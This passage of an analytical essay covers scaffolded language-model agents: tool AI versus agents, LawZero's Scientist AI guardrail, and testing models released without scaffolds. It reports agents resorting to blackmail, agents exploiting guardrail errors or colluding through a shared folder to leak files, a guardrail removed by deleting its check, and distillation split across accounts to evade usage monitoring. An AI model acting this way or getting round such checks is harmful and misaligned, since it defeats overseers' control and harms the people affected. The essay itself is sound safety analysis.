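In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also see an advantage for safety, because these systems store their goals in ordinary language that people can read. That is useful, but the stored text may not contain everything that drives the system. The agents that resorted to blackmail had harmless instructions, so whatever led them to it was not written in the request. The effect of a stored sentence also depends on how the program uses it. A faulty program could store "hold the party" but pass "cancel the party" to the model, and the system would then work against the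 goal we could read.

### The sceptics

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating scaffolded models as normal agents. They say we must be able to pick an agent out from its surroundings and recognise it as the same thing later. This is hard with scaffolded models because the model inside retains nothing between calls, can respond differently to the same prompt or may change course when the prompt is reworded, and interacts with the world only through text or other tokens. Adding a memory does not remove these problems, since the memory is more text, which can be cut, reordered or summarised badly.

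In the invoice task, losing the memory after the third call could ruin the run, because the model would no longer have a record of reading the first invoice. But this shows that the agent, if there is one, includes the memory. People can also lose track of a plan when they lose their notes. Variation and sensitivity to wording matter more when they change what the system is trying to do. If a reworded prompt makes the system reach the same total by different steps, it still has a stable goal, but not if the rewording makes it abandon the invoices. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring this kind of stability before, during and after deployment, which would be worthwhile even if we rejected their conclusion.

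Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, draw a higher standard from theories that tie the mind to a living body. By this standard, an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interaction with its environment. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. They prefer to call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", something that can take part in purposeful tasks but has no purpose of its own.

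A scaffold helps with the third condition, because the system can keep acting without waiting for a user. It does not help with the first, because the system still does not maintain itself, and someone else usually writes the goal. But the robot that learned a maze from reward fails for the same reasons, since it does not maintain itself either and its engineers chose the reward. This standard captures something important about living things, but we cannot use it to determine whether imitation produces less agency than reward does.

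Agency in the working sense requires only that the system choose its outputs for their later effects. The whole system can do this even if the model wants nothing between calls. A contributor to the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* compares scaffolded models to corporations, which can pursue long-term goals that no core component of them wants. If the invoice system corrects the backwards file and works around other unexpected obstacles, it is pursuing the total, even if its model would have written a poem just as readily given a different first line.

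## Does it matter if a developer chooses not to build the scaffold?

A developer that worries about agents could release a model on its own and leave out the loop, the tools and the memory. There is a simple argument that this would make almost no difference:

1. A scaffold costs very little compared with training a model.
2. Anyone who can send text to the model and read its replies can write one.
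3. Agents are more useful than models that only answer questions, and so worth more money.
4. If a capable model is widely available, someone will therefore turn it into an agent, whatever its developer intended.

Only one person with access to the model has to build a scaffold. If 10,000 people have access and each has an independent 0.1% chance of building one, the chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

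But the argument shows only that some agent will exist. A developer has more influence over how many people will use the agent, how well it will work, and which accounts and machines it can reach.

### The tool AI debate

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His main example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. For Karnofsky, tools and agents both calculate which action would do most to achieve some result, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so he expected advanced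 AI to work as a tool by default, which he thought would be extremely useful and much safer.

This also makes the proposal fragile. If a tool differs from an agent only in its last step, anyone who can change that step can turn the tool into an agent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised a different problem. In *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI that has to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person would reject the first if the tool described it honestly, but a summary might omit a drawback that matters to people or make the plan sound as attractive as possible. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources, including itself. The best plan may be to let the tool act, in which case it would advise its owner to build the scaffold.

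Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. A person who approves every step slows the process, and the delay matters more as the model gets faster. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to prepare a step and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person makes the process about 1.1 times faster. If a later model needs 5.4 seconds, removing the person makes it about 12 times faster.

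The person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the opposing team's human, some as trivial as a misclick.

Having a person check each step can still be worth the delay. If one step in a thousand would lose £10,000 and a minute's check would catch it, checking saves an average of £10 per step, more than most people earn in a minute. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

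Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, by not acting, and it can also choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

This supports training by reward more than it supports scaffolds, since a scaffold around a frozen predictor provides no such training. Many of Gwern's other examples are not agents in the working sense either. For example, a network that chooses which part of an image to examine more closely is not pursuing an outcome in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also challenges the assumption that very capable AI must be a single goal-directed agent. Gwern describes Drexler as predicting that narrow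 tools will outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

Companies have so far invested heavily in agents. In December 2026, OpenAI made its personal agents, called Dots, available to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In October, Meta's chief executive said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). At Davos in 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the pressure to automate work "irresistible" (Fortune, January 2026).

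These figures support the third premise, but they also show why a developer's choice can matter. Few of those 10 million people would have written a scaffold themselves. A company that doesn't offer an agent won't stop a determined programmer from building one, but it may greatly reduce the number of agents run by careless people, at least until a competitor offers one.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that holding back from building agents could backfire. If people are going to build agents anyway, every improvement in models that only plan and advise will make those agents more powerful when they arrive. The post therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on the planning models. This makes sense only if people would learn from early, weak agents how to control stronger ones, and if those lessons are worth more than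 the extra time gained by delaying agents.

### How a skill moves from the scaffold into the weights

A scaffold can also change the next model. Suppose the invoice program's prompt includes the sentence "Check whether any invoice replaces an earlier one." A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Run the system on 1,000 folders and save every run.
2. Keep only the runs that reached the correct total.
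3. Delete the sentence about replaced invoices from the saved prompts.
4. Train the model on the remaining text with the ordinary cloning loss.

The model now has to predict the check for replaced invoices without the instruction that originally caused it. If training works, the model will make the check by itself, and the next scaffold can leave the instruction out.

Kang and colleagues' student models similarly benefited from openings that the researchers gave only to the teacher. But training cannot move all of the scaffold's work into the weights. A program still has to open a file, however well the model has learned to request it.

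Scaffolds tend to get easier to write as models train on more records of agents at work. This training also makes a developer's restraint harder to maintain. If users publish records of their agents at work, those records may end up in the next base model's training text, even if its developer never built an agent.

Outsiders can use the same method on a model whose weights they don't have. They pay for access, run the model in their own scaffold, save what it does and train a different model on the records. Zhou and colleagues built OffSeeker this way.

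OffSeeker's training runs contained roughly 360,000 tool calls. A developer might notice that many from one customer, but split across 1,000 accounts they come to only about 360 each. Hiding the model's written reasoning is probably a better defence than watching for heavy use, because an outsider would then have to train on actions alone. Lin and colleagues' student models were much weaker on unfamiliar problems when trained that way. A student trained only on actions can still learn something, though, and the original developer can't withdraw the student's weights.

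### Four decisions, and who can reverse them

A developer who says "we have not built an agent" may have made any of four decisions, which differ greatly in how easily someone else can reverse them. This depends largely on whether access is closed (the model runs on the developer's computers) or the weights are open for anyone to download.

| Decision | Who can reverse it with closed access | Who can reverse it with open weights | Cost of reversing it |
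|---|---|---|---|
| Write no scaffold | Any customer who can call the model from a program | Anyone | Perhaps an afternoon's work, plus running costs |
| Do no training on agent trajectories | The developer, or customers if it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with suitable hardware | Thousands of recorded runs, plus the training |
| Give outsiders no access | The developer, or someone who steals the weights | Publication has already reversed it | For a thief, defeating the developer's security |
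| Grant no permissions | The owner of each account or machine | The owner of each account or machine | A few minutes per account |

Declining to write a scaffold is the weakest of these protections. It helps somewhat if the developer also restricts how people can access the model. If customers have only a chat window, a person can still do the scaffold's job by copying each command and result by hand, but at a minute per step, a 300-step task would take five hours.

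Declining to train on trajectories has a larger effect than declining to build the scaffold, because a model without that training often makes a worse agent, as Chen and Yuille's tests showed. Outsiders can't add the training to a closed model unless the developer lets them fine-tune it, although they can train a different model on its runs. If the weights are open, they can add it themselves, and doing so costs little compared with the original training.

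A developer has the most control over access to its model. A company that runs its own model can look for customers whose calls contain long records of commands and results, which a scaffold produces. It can then limit those customers, block them or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. The decision to publish the weights therefore matters most, and leaving out the scaffold adds very little protection.

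The people who use an agent mostly decide what permissions it has. An agent can't spend money from an account that nobody has connected to it, unless it breaks in or tricks someone into helping. Banks and employers can also refuse to let agents act on their systems. These limits protect accounts one at a time, but many people will connect theirs if the agent is useful enough.

The argument that scaffolds don't matter is therefore strong for open-weight models and closed models that anyone can call from a program. It is much weaker when the developer also controls access, and it has little bearing on permissions.

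### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an updated version of tool AI called Scientist AI. It argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, no goals and very few affordances. It can only take a question and a possible answer, and output the probability that the answer is true.

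Scientist AI differs from a base model in what it predicts. A base model trained on many claims that the Earth is flat learns that people write this. Scientist AI would take as given only that someone wrote each claim, and would look for the best explanation, which might be that a group of people share a false belief. Its developers could then ask it whether the Earth is flat, and not just what a person would say. They hope this will also keep the system from picking up human drives such as self-preservation, because it would learn to explain people's goals without imitating them.

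Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn this system into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question. The design has no memory between questions, but the user's program could supply it.

The proposed technical answer is a guardrail. A second instance of Scientist AI estimates the probability that a question, answer or action will cause harm, and a program blocks anything above a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose installing it at once has a 90% chance of working and a 5% chance of causing a serious failure, while testing it first lowers these chances to 80% and 0.1%. With a limit of 1%, the program tests the patch first, but if someone deletes the line that checks for harm,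 it installs the patch at once.

A guardrail protects well against mistakes by people who keep it, but not at all against people who can remove it. Making the predictor honest doesn't solve this, because if blackmail is the plan most likely to achieve a goal, an accurate predictor will give it the highest probability of success. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse, and also call for security, laws and international treaties.

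### What LawZero has done since

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main theoretical result so far is from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that secretly works towards harm, provided that nothing in training rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Their bound is

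P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The bound follows almost directly from these definitions, so the result is only as strong as the argument that R and C are small. The paper gives reasons to expect this but does not measure either number in a trained system.

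The training rules would also prevent LawZero from selecting successful scaffolded runs and training the predictor to repeat them, which is how skills from such runs get into the weights. LawZero could add the results of using the predictor to a later dataset, but only as observations to explain. Someone else with the weights could train the predictor to repeat successful runs, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

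The paper does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. It puts any agency the system needs into a scaffold. People can read and audit the scaffold's code, which is a good reason to care who writes it and how, even if someone is bound to write one.

In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the host raised the criticism that this kind of predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that LawZero intends to turn it into one after building the guardrail. His *Introducing LawZero* had already mentioned safe agents as an eventual aim. He now says that companies want agents and will adopt a safer method more readily if it can provide them.

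Bengio's main concern is that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that searches through 50,000 harmful proposals will find about five that pass. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network, and rejecting actions when the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. He accepts that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could still remove the guardrail.

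In July, LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA. In September it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. The money will help pay for researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But the case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. The July paper specifies what the system for labelling the training data must do but does not supply a finished method.

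### Testing a model released without a scaffold

If other people can write the scaffold, a developer who tests only the bare model hasn't tested what many users will run. Even a test with one scaffold can mislead. A specialised scaffold nearly doubled one model's score in Rodionov's games, so a developer who tested only with a general scaffold could approve a model that exceeds the limit with a specialised one.

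The tests should therefore include the best scaffolds that outsiders could plausibly write, with realistic tools and enough computing power to use them well. Developers who plan to release a model's weights should also fine-tune it on agent trajectories before testing it, because someone else can do so after release. These developers should also leave a larger margin for error. If a better scaffold appears a year later, the developer of a closed model can retest the model and restrict access, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

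No set of tests can cover every scaffold. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that when a fixed language model is connected to a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether the resulting agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limits on memory and running time make the problem solvable in principle, but it remains intractable in general. The result concerns all possible agents, so it doesn't rule out useful evidence about a particular one.

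Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might have access to confidential files but no internet connection, while another can post online but can't open those files. Each could pass a test for leaking secrets on its own. If a user gives them a shared folder, the first can save a summary of the files there and the second can publish it.
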